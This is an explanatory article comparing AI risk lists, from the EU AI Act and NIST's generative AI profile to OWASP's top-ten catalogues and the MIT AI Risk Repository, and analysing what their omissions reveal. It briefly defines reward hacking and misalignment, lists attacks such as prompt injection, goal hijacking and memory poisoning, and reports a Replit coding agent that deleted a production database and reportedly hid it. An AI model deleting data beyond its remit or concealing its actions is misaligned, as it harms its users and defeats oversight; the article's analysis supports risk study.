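# Why AI risk lists differ, and what their omissions show

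## What AI risk lists are and who writes them

An AI risk list is any published list of things that could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2020, governments, standards bodies, AI developers, security firms, researchers and newsrooms have produced such lists, and they disagree a good deal about what to include. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some comes from who wrote each list, for which readers, and under what legal pressure.

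Worker surveillance is one example. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One of its principles was that nobody should use AI at work in ways that "worsen job quality" or "encourage undue worker surveillance". *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared government and company policies, including 16 usage policies from nine developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's DeepSeek. None of the 16 listed this kind of harm to workers.

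That gap shows less than it may seem to, because Biden's words were a principle rather than a prohibition. Federal agencies had to follow the principle in carrying out the order, but it bound no private employer, so Biden could put worse jobs on the list without anyone having to police them. A developer that copied the same words into its rules for customers would have had to decide which customers' monitoring software went too far, and then cut those customers off. The gap also doesn't show whether anyone at the nine companies discussed the matter.

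### The kinds of list

Laws and executive orders are the lists with the widest reach. Legislators and heads of government write them for the companies they bind, the regulators who enforce them and the courts. A legislator who leaves out a risk faces criticism at worst, but companies then owe no duty under that law for that risk. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, has an annex of "high-risk" uses that bring duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, lists software that scores job applicants for a recruiter as high-risk. It does not count software that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy, so the maker of that software owes none of the high-risk duties.

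Committees write technical standards. At ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, national standards bodies send members to these committees, and the readers are mostly managers and auditors. Following a standard is voluntary, so a committee that overlooks a risk breaks no rule. Omissions matter more when a standard supports a law. Once the European Commission has assessed a European standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the matching legal requirement, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science advisory body. If the standard misses a risk, enforcement could then miss it too. The Commission therefore sends observers to the drafting, and each standard will include an annex matching its clauses to the law, according to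 the Commission's *General FAQ*.

AI developers write two quite different lists. One is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a company's models. A customer can pursue a use the policy leaves out without breaching the contract, unless a catch-all rule covers it. In 2024, for example, the French developer Mistral had no rules aimed at societal harms and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Bans are also hard to enforce when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because people can run it on their own machines and the developer can't cut off their access.

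A safety framework concerns the company's own conduct. In it, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) names the severe dangers it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commits to certain steps if a model reaches a set threshold. Researchers, officials and the company's staff read these documents closely. If a danger is missing from the framework, it has no threshold, and the company has made no commitment there that would hold back a release because of it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* left safety frameworks out because its subject was what companies legally forbid, which is a different question from the one the frameworks address.

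Companies with publicly traded shares also list threats to their business in filings for investors. Lawyers and finance staff write these lists, and they may have more to fear from leaving something out than the other writers discussed here. In the United States, shareholders can sue a company whose filing misled them by omitting a fact that a reasonable investor would have thought important, a test that lawyers call materiality. Few people sue over an unnecessary warning, so the lists tend to be long. But the test concerns the investor's money, so a harm to strangers that never affects the company's finances will usually fail it.

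The remaining authors face no legal penalty. Security specialists compile catalogues of ways to attack or break AI systems. One example is the top-ten list for language-model applications published by OWASP, a nonprofit software-security foundation. The catalogues' readers are the engineers who defend such systems and the firms that sell defences. An author who misses an attack loses some standing and fixes the omission in the next edition. The catalogues rarely mention job losses, since these are not a flaw an engineer can patch.

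Researchers build taxonomies, which sort risks into types so that other people can compare and count them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 types. Academics can expect colleagues to point out omissions, and the MIT team updates its database regularly. But because the team collects risks from existing frameworks, it misses any risk that none of them describes.

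Finally, journalists list AI risks in news features for the general public, where space is limited. If a reporter leaves out a risk, an editor or annoyed reader may point it out, but more often nobody notices, because few readers have a fuller list to compare it with.

Each of these lists has a scope rule, a stated or implied test that a risk must pass to be included. Readers often have to infer the rule, but the AI Act, unusually, states one for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. If an older, weaker model could cause the same harm, the harm fails the first part of the test, however serious it is.

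### Two meanings of "risk"

Authors writing for the same readers can still mean different things by "risk". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It is concerned with harm to the interests that the law protects, which Article 1 lists as health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection (from the copy kept by ETO, a technology-policy observatory at Georgetown University).

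ISO's parent standard on risk management, from 2018, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a wording that the EU's railway agency reproduces in ERA's *Risk*. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect can be good, such as a product selling twice as well as its maker expected. ISO and IEC applied this approach to AI in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). The committee added a note that other standards use "risk" only for bad outcomes, and that the difference often causes confusion. The JRC objected that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while standards for the AI Act have to put individuals first.

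Arcangelo Leone de Castris of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, labels the two approaches "product safety" and "organisational". Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* classifies the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST as "organisational", even though NIST multiplies probability by consequences much as the EU does. That classification is disputable, since NIST's own examples include harm to people. But it shows that which approach a framework takes depends on whose losses it counts as well as on the formula it uses.

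A biased hiring tool shows the difference. Suppose a program compares CVs with a firm's past hiring records and gives the recruiter a top five. The European Commission describes a similar tool and warns that it could rank candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, lower or leave them out. On a list that uses the AI Act's definition of risk, the entry would read something like "unfair exclusion of qualified applicants". The size of the risk would depend on how often the tool misjudges people and how much missing out on a job harms them.

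For a firm that uses the tool and defines risk in the ISO sense, the objective is to fill posts quickly, cheaply and within the law. Its entry would read more like "discrimination claims, bad publicity, good candidates missed". It might also list faster hiring as an opportunity created by the same software. Leone de Castris sorts the harms to a company into financial, reputational and legal ones, and points out that the same event can also injure people outside it.

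A lawsuit shows how the two entries can change independently. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a personnel software company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government (2025), in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, reported that a federal court in San Francisco had let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Workday has argued, according to HR Dive, that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, but the California district court where Mobley sued rejected it in 2017.

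If such a tool wrongly screens out a 55-year-old applicant, the harm to that person is the same whether or not courts accept Workday's reading of the law. Where they do accept it, the vendor has less legal exposure for that rejection, and the entry on its risk list can shrink too.

In practice the gap is narrower than the definitions suggest. ISO/IEC also advises organisations to consult the people their systems affect and to watch for effects on fairness, privacy, employment and human rights. A careful firm that followed this advice would probably list the rejected applicants too. But it would include them because it had chosen to make their treatment one of its concerns, and a less careful firm could use the same definition and leave them off.

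### Terms that recur in the lists

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models that draft contracts, write code and tutor children. Other companies can also build these models into their own products, which makes the risks harder to list. A CV screener has one use, so its maker can work through the people it might hurt. The maker of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will do with it, and has to either guess at their uses or list dangers based on what the model can do.

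Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes two ways it can arise during development. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that suited the training examples, then pursues it in situations where doing so causes harm. Neither requires human wrongdoing, so there is no customer behaviour for the developer to forbid, which is one reason misalignment fits awkwardly in a usage policy.

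Power concentration is the risk that AI places wealth and control in the hands of those who own or run advanced systems. The MIT taxonomy lists it separately from rising inequality and worse jobs, the type that would cover most of the concerns about workers in Biden's order. Power concentration fits the ISO definition of risk poorly, because a company that gains power through AI has presumably met its objectives and would record the event as an opportunity, if it recorded it at all. It also fits the AI Act's definition poorly, because the losses are spread thinly across whole societies and nobody has a reliable way to estimate their probability.

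### The main lists, 2020 to 2026

- October 2020: Microsoft and MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, publish a matrix of attacks on machine-learning systems with several partners.
- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- December 2021: researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out 21 ethical and social risks of language models.
- January 2023: NIST issues its AI Risk Management Framework.
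- February 2023: ISO and IEC publish their guidance on AI risk management.
- August 2023: OWASP releases the first full version of its top ten for language-model applications.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- July 2024: NIST adds a profile of 12 risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content.
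- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, and the MIT researchers release their repository.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order, in a long list of rescissions that the Federal Register (2025) printed that month.
- August 2025: the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models begin to apply, by the dates in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide.
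- May 2026: the European Commission publishes draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), reported.

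## How omissions are measured and what they can show

To find out what a list of AI risks leaves out, a researcher has to compare it with a longer list, called the reference set. A list's coverage is the share of risks in the reference set that it includes, and the remaining risks are its omissions.

Several studies use the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository as their reference set. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the public statements of 200 large companies, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced a related machine-assisted mapping of over 1,000 governance documents. Any flaw in the repository can carry over into the studies that rely on it.

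### How the MIT team built the repository

Peter Slattery of MIT's FutureTech group led the work described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". With later additions from reference lists and experts, they had 17,288 records.

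Two researchers then screened titles and abstracts, using software that learns from each decision and moves likely candidates up the queue. Among other conditions for stopping, they had to reach 50 irrelevant records in a row. That left 9,343 records that neither researcher read. They caught one mistake in the software's ranking. A bug had placed one of four papers they knew it should find several thousand records down the queue. A second model brought that paper up within two records.

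The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It added 22 more by March 2025 and another nine by December 2025, based on further suggestions, many from people whose documents were already included.

The repository includes only documents that set out a broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded documents about a single sector, place, tool or kind of risk, and any not in English. They added the exclusion for documents about a single kind of risk after registering their study plan.

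Five team members copied each risk category into a spreadsheet in its authors' own wording, with the page number. When they sorted the entries, they found that some authors classified risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. The two kinds of category would not fit into one scheme, so the team made two.

For each scheme, the researchers sorted entries into an existing classification, looked at what did not fit, changed the categories and repeated the process. The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI systems could become dangerous. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system's release. Each of these three factors also has an "other" category for unclear cases.

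The domain taxonomy, which contains the 24 types, started from a list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That list had six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. Many entries did not fit any of them, such as those on security weaknesses, systems that fail or pursue their own goals, and races between developers. The team building the taxonomy added categories for these and ended with seven domains. They acknowledge that a starting framework influences how everything is sorted. A team that started from a list of catastrophic risks might have divided the risks into different types.

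One person sorted each entry and discussed doubtful ones with colleagues. In *The AI risk repository*, a peer-reviewed version of the paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

### What the counts say

The 2025 revision of the original paper covered 65 documents and 1,612 entries. Documents mentioned an average of 8 of the 24 types, with a range of 1 to 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of documents. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, appeared in 21%. AI welfare, meaning the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appeared in 3%.

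The paper gives the top score, 19 of 24, as 70%, but it is 79%. The wrong figure is probably left over from the first version of the repository, which had only 23 types. *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, August 2024) put the highest coverage at 70%, which is what 16 of 23 rounds to.

The 2026 version included 74 documents and 1,725 entries. The average document still covered 8 of the 24 categories, and the most complete covered 20, or 83%. Only two documents discussed AI welfare. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that a concept found in two frameworks is entered twice, so there are fewer than 1,725 distinct risks.

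These averages mostly describe researchers' lists. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 revision, 35 had a corresponding author at a university and 15 had one in industry. The other 15 came from governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. Eight of the 65 defined risk explicitly, and 25 gave no detailed account of how they arrived at their categories. An average of 8 out of 24 is therefore a fair benchmark for an academic taxonomy, but a poor one for a company's rules for customers or a security catalogue, whose authors never set out to be broad.

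### How counting rules change the result

Toxic content makes up 8% of the entries in the 2025 database and discrimination 6%, so by that measure authors give toxic content more attention. But discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and toxic content in only 33%. This can happen when a few authors split toxic content into many sub-types.

The rule of one type per entry also affects which omissions are recorded. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which covers what a system is able to do, regardless of who or what causes the harm. If the coder chose the first type, a document with one entry on AI and bioweapons would count as omitting the second, although its author had plainly thought about both. This may explain some of the difference between the two types (57% of documents against 25%). About 13%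 of entries have no type at all, because they were too vague or did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

Changing what is counted shifts measured coverage most for EU law. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorts risks into 45 mid-level categories. It finds 23 of them (51%) in the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it includes recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. When it counts only risks that come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, it finds 7 (16%).

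The smaller count leaves out the GDPR, much of which is binding, as well as the recitals. Which count to use depends mainly on the question. Someone who wants to know which dangers EU legislators had thought about should include the recitals, but a company's lawyer who wants to know what the AI Act requires should leave them out.

The same researchers gave a company half a point when its policy mentioned a category without elaborating. They also left out several large firms, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, because their policies were too general to add anything to the taxonomy. Leaving them out was sensible for building a taxonomy, but it means the coverage figures for companies come from those with the most detailed rules.

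A high coverage score is not always a good sign. DeepSeek had the broadest coverage of the nine developers, partly because its rules include bans on "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests". The researchers describe the Chinese regulators' demand for some of these bans as censorship, yet a developer that leaves them out scores lower.

Reference sets also change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions between August 2024 and December 2025. Multi-agent risk, which arises when AI systems collude, come into conflict or set off failures in one another, became the repository's 24th type of risk only in 2025. A 2021 taxonomy that doesn't cover this risk has an omission when compared with the newer version, but not when compared with the earlier ones.

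Adding documents also changes the figures. Competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of documents in August 2024 and in 21% in the 2025 revision, after the team had added 22 documents. Such a rise can happen without any author revising an old list, so it does not show that the original authors changed their minds.

### Expert judgement as a second yardstick

Coverage counts all omissions equally, so leaving out toxic content lowers a list's coverage as much as leaving out cyberattacks. To weigh omissions, researchers need to measure how bad each risk is, but many AI risks have no record of past harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts instead.

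The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's anonymized answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts on the panel, who came from 37 countries, 214 finished. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

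For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

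Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 types. With precautions, the chance stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power concentration. No type fell below 5%. The table lists the five types with the highest average severity, along with the share of documents in the 2025 revision of the MIT paper that mention each.

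| Risk type | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 21% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 57% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 41% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 37% |

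Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics stand out because experts rate them as bad as anything on the list, yet about three-quarters of documents omit them. The order within the table means little because only 0.05 of a point separates the top from the bottom and the intervals overlap.

The probabilities should be treated with caution. The panel members specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters did. People worried about AI may also be more likely to complete a long survey about its dangers. The team invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed it. Members rated only their own subjects, so specialists in cyberattacks helped to set the score for cyberattacks, and someone who thought that subject overblown may never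 have rated it.

The scale also has problems. A test run showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so the team raised the financial threshold for catastrophe to $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion now falls into a gap between two levels. The threshold is also low compared with those in some forecasting tournaments, one of which set it at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that such tournaments estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

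Each expert picked the three risks that most concerned them, and these choices only partly matched the severity scores. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity.

The limits of expert severity ratings are clearest for AI welfare. The rubric covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, but not harm to an AI system. Experts struggled to apply it to AI welfare and gave low ratings. The team left AI welfare out of its charts and warned readers not to conclude from the ratings that the risk is unimportant. The ratings therefore can't show whether the 97% of documents that omit AI welfare are right to do so.

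This measure is also not independent of the first, because it uses the same 24 types and several of the same researchers ran both projects. The panel could not rate any serious risk that was missing from the taxonomy.

### Why an author might leave a risk out

Suppose that a list omits a risk that experts think serious. That leaves at least five explanations, and they predict different things.

A list may omit a risk because it is out of scope. If so, we would expect its author to omit other risks that fail the same test, including ones that would be harmless or flattering to mention, and to name the risk willingly in a document with a different purpose. Of the 13 sets of company policies in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, only Stability AI's named non-consensual nudity. Stability makes image generators, and the researchers suggest that a firm whose models produce only text has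 less reason to mention it.

If an author left out a risk because they judged it minor, it should be missing from everything they write, for any reader, until the evidence changes.

At first, a list that omits a risk looks the same whether its author missed the risk or thought it minor. Once other people have published the risk and it is well known, an author who had missed it should add it at the next revision, while one who thinks it minor will probably still leave it out.

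Risks that are hard to measure or act on are likely to appear in preambles, principles and essays, but not in lists where an entry brings a duty, a test or a ban. The gap between the AI Act's recitals and its requirements fits this pattern. The researchers who measured that gap say policymakers often decide what to make mandatory based on what companies can feasibly do.

Finally, authors may omit a risk because admitting it would hurt them. If so, they should omit it more often than equally well-informed authors who have no such reason, and they should name it where omitting it would hurt them more, for instance in a filing that shareholders could sue over. This explanation is easy to confuse with the previous one, because taking responsibility for a risk that is hard to act on is often also harmful to the author.

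Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing lists, most simply lists by different authors. Only two developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, include "disrupting social order" in their policies. Both are Chinese, and China's regulations name risks of this kind, so the legal setting is the likely reason. The comparison works less well when authors differ in several ways at once, and it does not work when nobody lists the risk, as with harm to workers.

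Comparing one author's lists for different readers is more revealing, because the author's knowledge stays the same. DeepSeek's rules for its online platform covered nearly all of the 17 categories of harmful content. Its licence for a downloadable model covered only five in any detail, though DeepSeek had certainly noticed the other 12 or so. The difficulty of enforcing bans on downloaded models may be one reason, but it can't be the only one unless DeepSeek and Meta saw that difficulty very differently. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models was more detailed than the terms for its own AI service.

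The remaining comparison follows one author over time. OpenAI's 2023 usage policy had entries on depicting violence and on military uses, and its 2024 policy did not. The company already knew of these risks when it deleted the entries. The researchers thought the change might reflect a new focus or a new legal strategy, but could not say which. The 2024 policy was more general in several places, so the company may have been simplifying it. However, it also added detail on political manipulation and was the only policy to name discouraging people from voting, so it was not just a shorter version of the old one. To explain the deletions, a researcher would need to know what else happened around that time, such as a new law, a contract or a complaint.

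### How much an omission shifts the odds

A small calculation shows how much weight a single omission can bear. Suppose a reader has no idea what an author thinks of some risk, and gives even odds that the author considers it minor rather than serious. The reader then finds that the author's list omits it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (omission rate among authors who think the risk minor ÷ omission rate among authors who think it serious)

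How strongly an omission suggests that an author thinks a risk minor depends on how often authors who think it serious also leave it out. Suppose an author is equally likely to hold either view, and 90% of those who think the risk minor leave it out. If 60% of those who think it serious also leave it out, because of scope, cost or difficulty, the odds that an author who omits it thinks it minor are 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. If only 10% of those who think it serious leave it out, the odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

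Those rates are invented, but the MIT counts limit how high the ratio can be for some risks. Competitive dynamics is missing from 79% of the documents in the 2025 revision. Suppose half of the authors thought it minor and all of these omitted it. They account for 50 of the 79 percentage points. The other 29 must come from the half who thought it serious, so 58% of that half omitted it too. The ratio is then at most 100 to 58, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a maximum of 1.06 for AI welfare, so its absence from a list is almost no evidence of what the author thinks. The counts set no maximum for discrimination, because only 37% of documents omit it, and all of those could come from authors who think it minor.

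Including a risk can be better evidence than omitting it. At the 90% and 60% omission rates, 10% of authors who think the risk is minor mention it, compared with 40% of those who think it is serious, so a mention is 4-to-1 evidence that the author takes the risk seriously.

The formula also applies to motives. Suppose that a developer that wanted to keep quiet about power concentration would omit it 90% of the time. In the MIT set, 59% of documents omit it, and universities produced more than half of that set. If developers with nothing to hide omit it at the same rate, an omission raises the odds that a developer wants to keep quiet from even to about 1.5 to 1, which is weak grounds for an accusation. The 59% is also a weak comparison, since taxonomies are broader than usage policies. Usage policies by organisations with no stake would be a better one, but only companies that offer AI models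 have much reason to write such policies.

Several omissions together can be stronger evidence than one, because a reader can multiply their ratios. Two omissions at 1.5 each give 2.25 to 1, but only if the authors made their choices independently, and they often don't. Weidinger is the first author of three of the 65 documents in the 2025 revision, and 20 of the 65 are narrative reviews of earlier literature, so a risk that a few early authors overlooked can be missing from many later lists for that reason alone.

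## Standards bodies and security vendors

If authors tend to leave out risks that are hard to act on, this tendency should be clearest in lists for readers who must act on every entry, such as those written by standards bodies and security specialists. These readers look for controls, meaning tests, settings and procedures that make a harm less likely or less serious, and they cannot act on an entry that has none.

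### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The order is alphabetical and doesn't rank them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, when a model confidently states something false
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
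- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too much alike
- poor arrangements between people and AI, such as trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it
- damage to the quality of public information, including disinformation campaigns
- information security, which covers both attacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems
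- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children
- third-party data, models and software that nobody vetted properly

Biden's executive order required NIST to write the profile. NIST consulted an open online working group but limited the group to four subjects: governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. All four are things an organisation can do, and most of NIST's suggested actions address them.

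NIST gives a different rule for choosing the risks themselves. It included those that had empirical evidence by mid-2024 and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. That would exclude much of what people then feared about misalignment. But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its entry on weapons begins with what might happen "in the future" and cites studies in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine.

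Unlike weapons, job losses are not covered by any of NIST's twelve entries. Just before the list, NIST mentions labour markets as an example of effects that go beyond a single system, and notes in a footnote that few studies had looked at generative AI in particular. The omission is more likely due to the difficulty of testing than to thin evidence, since NIST listed weapons despite thin evidence. A developer can test whether a model helps with a pathogen and then block the answer, but no similar test shows whether a model will put people out of work.

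The environmental entry complicates this explanation, because NIST admits there is no agreed way to estimate the damage. It does suggest that developers make smaller versions of a model that use less energy. A risk without a good measure could still make the list if there was a plausible way to act on it.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this reading. It lists 831 controls from 13 frameworks, including 203 from NIST's profile, the most from any one document. Of the 831, 127 were for testing and auditing, 28 for assessing effects on society, such as those on jobs and power, and 11 for managing environmental impact. Authors may skip job losses because there are few controls for them, or propose few controls because nobody has listed job losses, and the counts don't show which. The sample also leaned towards documents for developers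 of the most capable models.

### Controls without a list of risks

ISO and IEC leave the choice of risks to each organisation. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary of the guidance from the US member of ISO, lists eleven objectives for managers to consider, including fairness, privacy, safety and environmental impact. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as faulty hardware, the level of automation and immature technology. These are mostly causes, so they can't be compared directly with the MIT types. A high level of automation could lead to a crash, an unfair loan decision or job losses, depending on the firm.

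ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and auditors can certify a company against it. It requires a risk assessment and, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, an assessment of each system's impacts, including on safety and fairness. One annex gives a reference set of controls, and a company must document why it excludes any of them, according to *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, an explainer from the software vendor Splunk. Another annex suggests risk sources, but companies don't have to use them. Auditors therefore have a standard list of controls to check but no equivalent list of risks.

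*ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, calls the standard "light on detail" and suggests it will suit organisations that already have their own frameworks. Organisations without one have to identify the risks themselves and can easily miss some. Leone de Castris combined the two ISO/IEC standards with NIST's framework and a Chinese one, and produced a table of hazards that runs from data theft to damaged infrastructure. The table, which Leone de Castris calls non-exhaustive, has no entry for job losses or power concentration.

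### How OWASP picks its tens

OWASP's list for language-model applications is much narrower. The third version came out in August 2026, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, gives the entries in order:

1. Prompt injection: text that makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure.
3. Excessive agency: the application gives a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs.
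4. Supply chain: compromised models, data or software from outside.
5. Data and model poisoning: tampering with what a model learns from.
6. Unbounded consumption: somebody runs up huge computing bills or stalls the service.
7. Misinformation.
8. Hidden context exposure: users extract instructions and other material that they aren't supposed to see.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the searchable stores of documents that a model draws on.
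10. Improper output handling: other software uses a model's output without checking it.

OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts for its list. Experts had voted on earlier versions, but this time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The security vendor ReversingLabs reports that software classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the incidents. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, because the organisers did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

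The two sources disagreed sharply in places. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP argues that few successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were less dangerous than practitioners think, and the count is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

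It is also unclear how OWASP combined the sources. Invicti says the two sources agreed fully on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, its weighted average rank would be 2. Prompt injection, ranked first in the vote and 11th or lower in the data, would average at least 3.5 and lose the top place. OWASP must have used something finer than ranks, such as vote shares, or added its own judgement.

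Misinformation had the reverse problem. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. OWASP defines the risk as a wrong answer that leads a person or a program to take a wrong action. This definition leaves out the effect of false information on elections or public trust, which NIST includes.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, systems that carry out several steps using software tools. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced its ten entries:

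1. Attackers hijack an agent's goal.
2. Agents misuse legitimate tools.
3. Agents act with credentials they shouldn't have.
4. Agents load compromised outside components.
5. Agents run unsafe code.
6. Attackers poison an agent's memory.
7. Attackers forge messages between agents.
8. One failure sets off others.
9. People trust an agent too much and approve something harmful.
10. Agents go rogue.

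Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe a process of public comments and expert review, with no ballot or weighting of incident data. The review board included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, adds that the project consulted JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The launch post describes the ten risks as not theoretical, but names an incident for only six of them. One of the six, an attack on the Auto-GPT agent, was a demonstration by security researchers.

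The tenth entry shows how a risk can get onto a security list once it resembles one that security teams already handle. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say it covers misalignment and concealment. Their example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database and then, according to the company's chief executive, hid the deletion. Sotiropoulos treats such an agent as an insider threat, like a dishonest employee, and recommends narrow permissions and monitoring. The case is thin evidence of misalignment, because by the same account the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task, which may have been an ordinary error. NIST has promised to add risks as evidence appears, so cases like this could bring misalignment into a later profile. However, the Trump administration has since told NIST to revise the parent framework.

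### What each list lacks

The table below shows this reference's own coding of the three lists against the MIT taxonomy. "Yes" means an entry is mainly or explicitly about the risk type. "Part" means an entry covers only a portion of the type, or mentions it as a cause or effect of something else. One entry can count under several types. The OWASP coding is based on the entries' names and published summaries.

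| MIT risk type | NIST profile | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Yes | Part | No |
| Toxic content | Yes | Part | No |
| Unequal performance across groups | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False information | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Yes | No | No |
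| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | No | No |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | Part | No | Part |
| Overreliance | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Loss of human agency | No | No | No |
| Power concentration | No | No | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | No | No |
| Devaluation of human effort | Part | No | No |
| Competitive dynamics | No | No | No |
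| Governance failure | No | No | No |
| Environmental harm | Yes | No | No |
| Misalignment | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Part | No | Part |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Part | Part | Part |
| Lack of transparency | Part | No | No |
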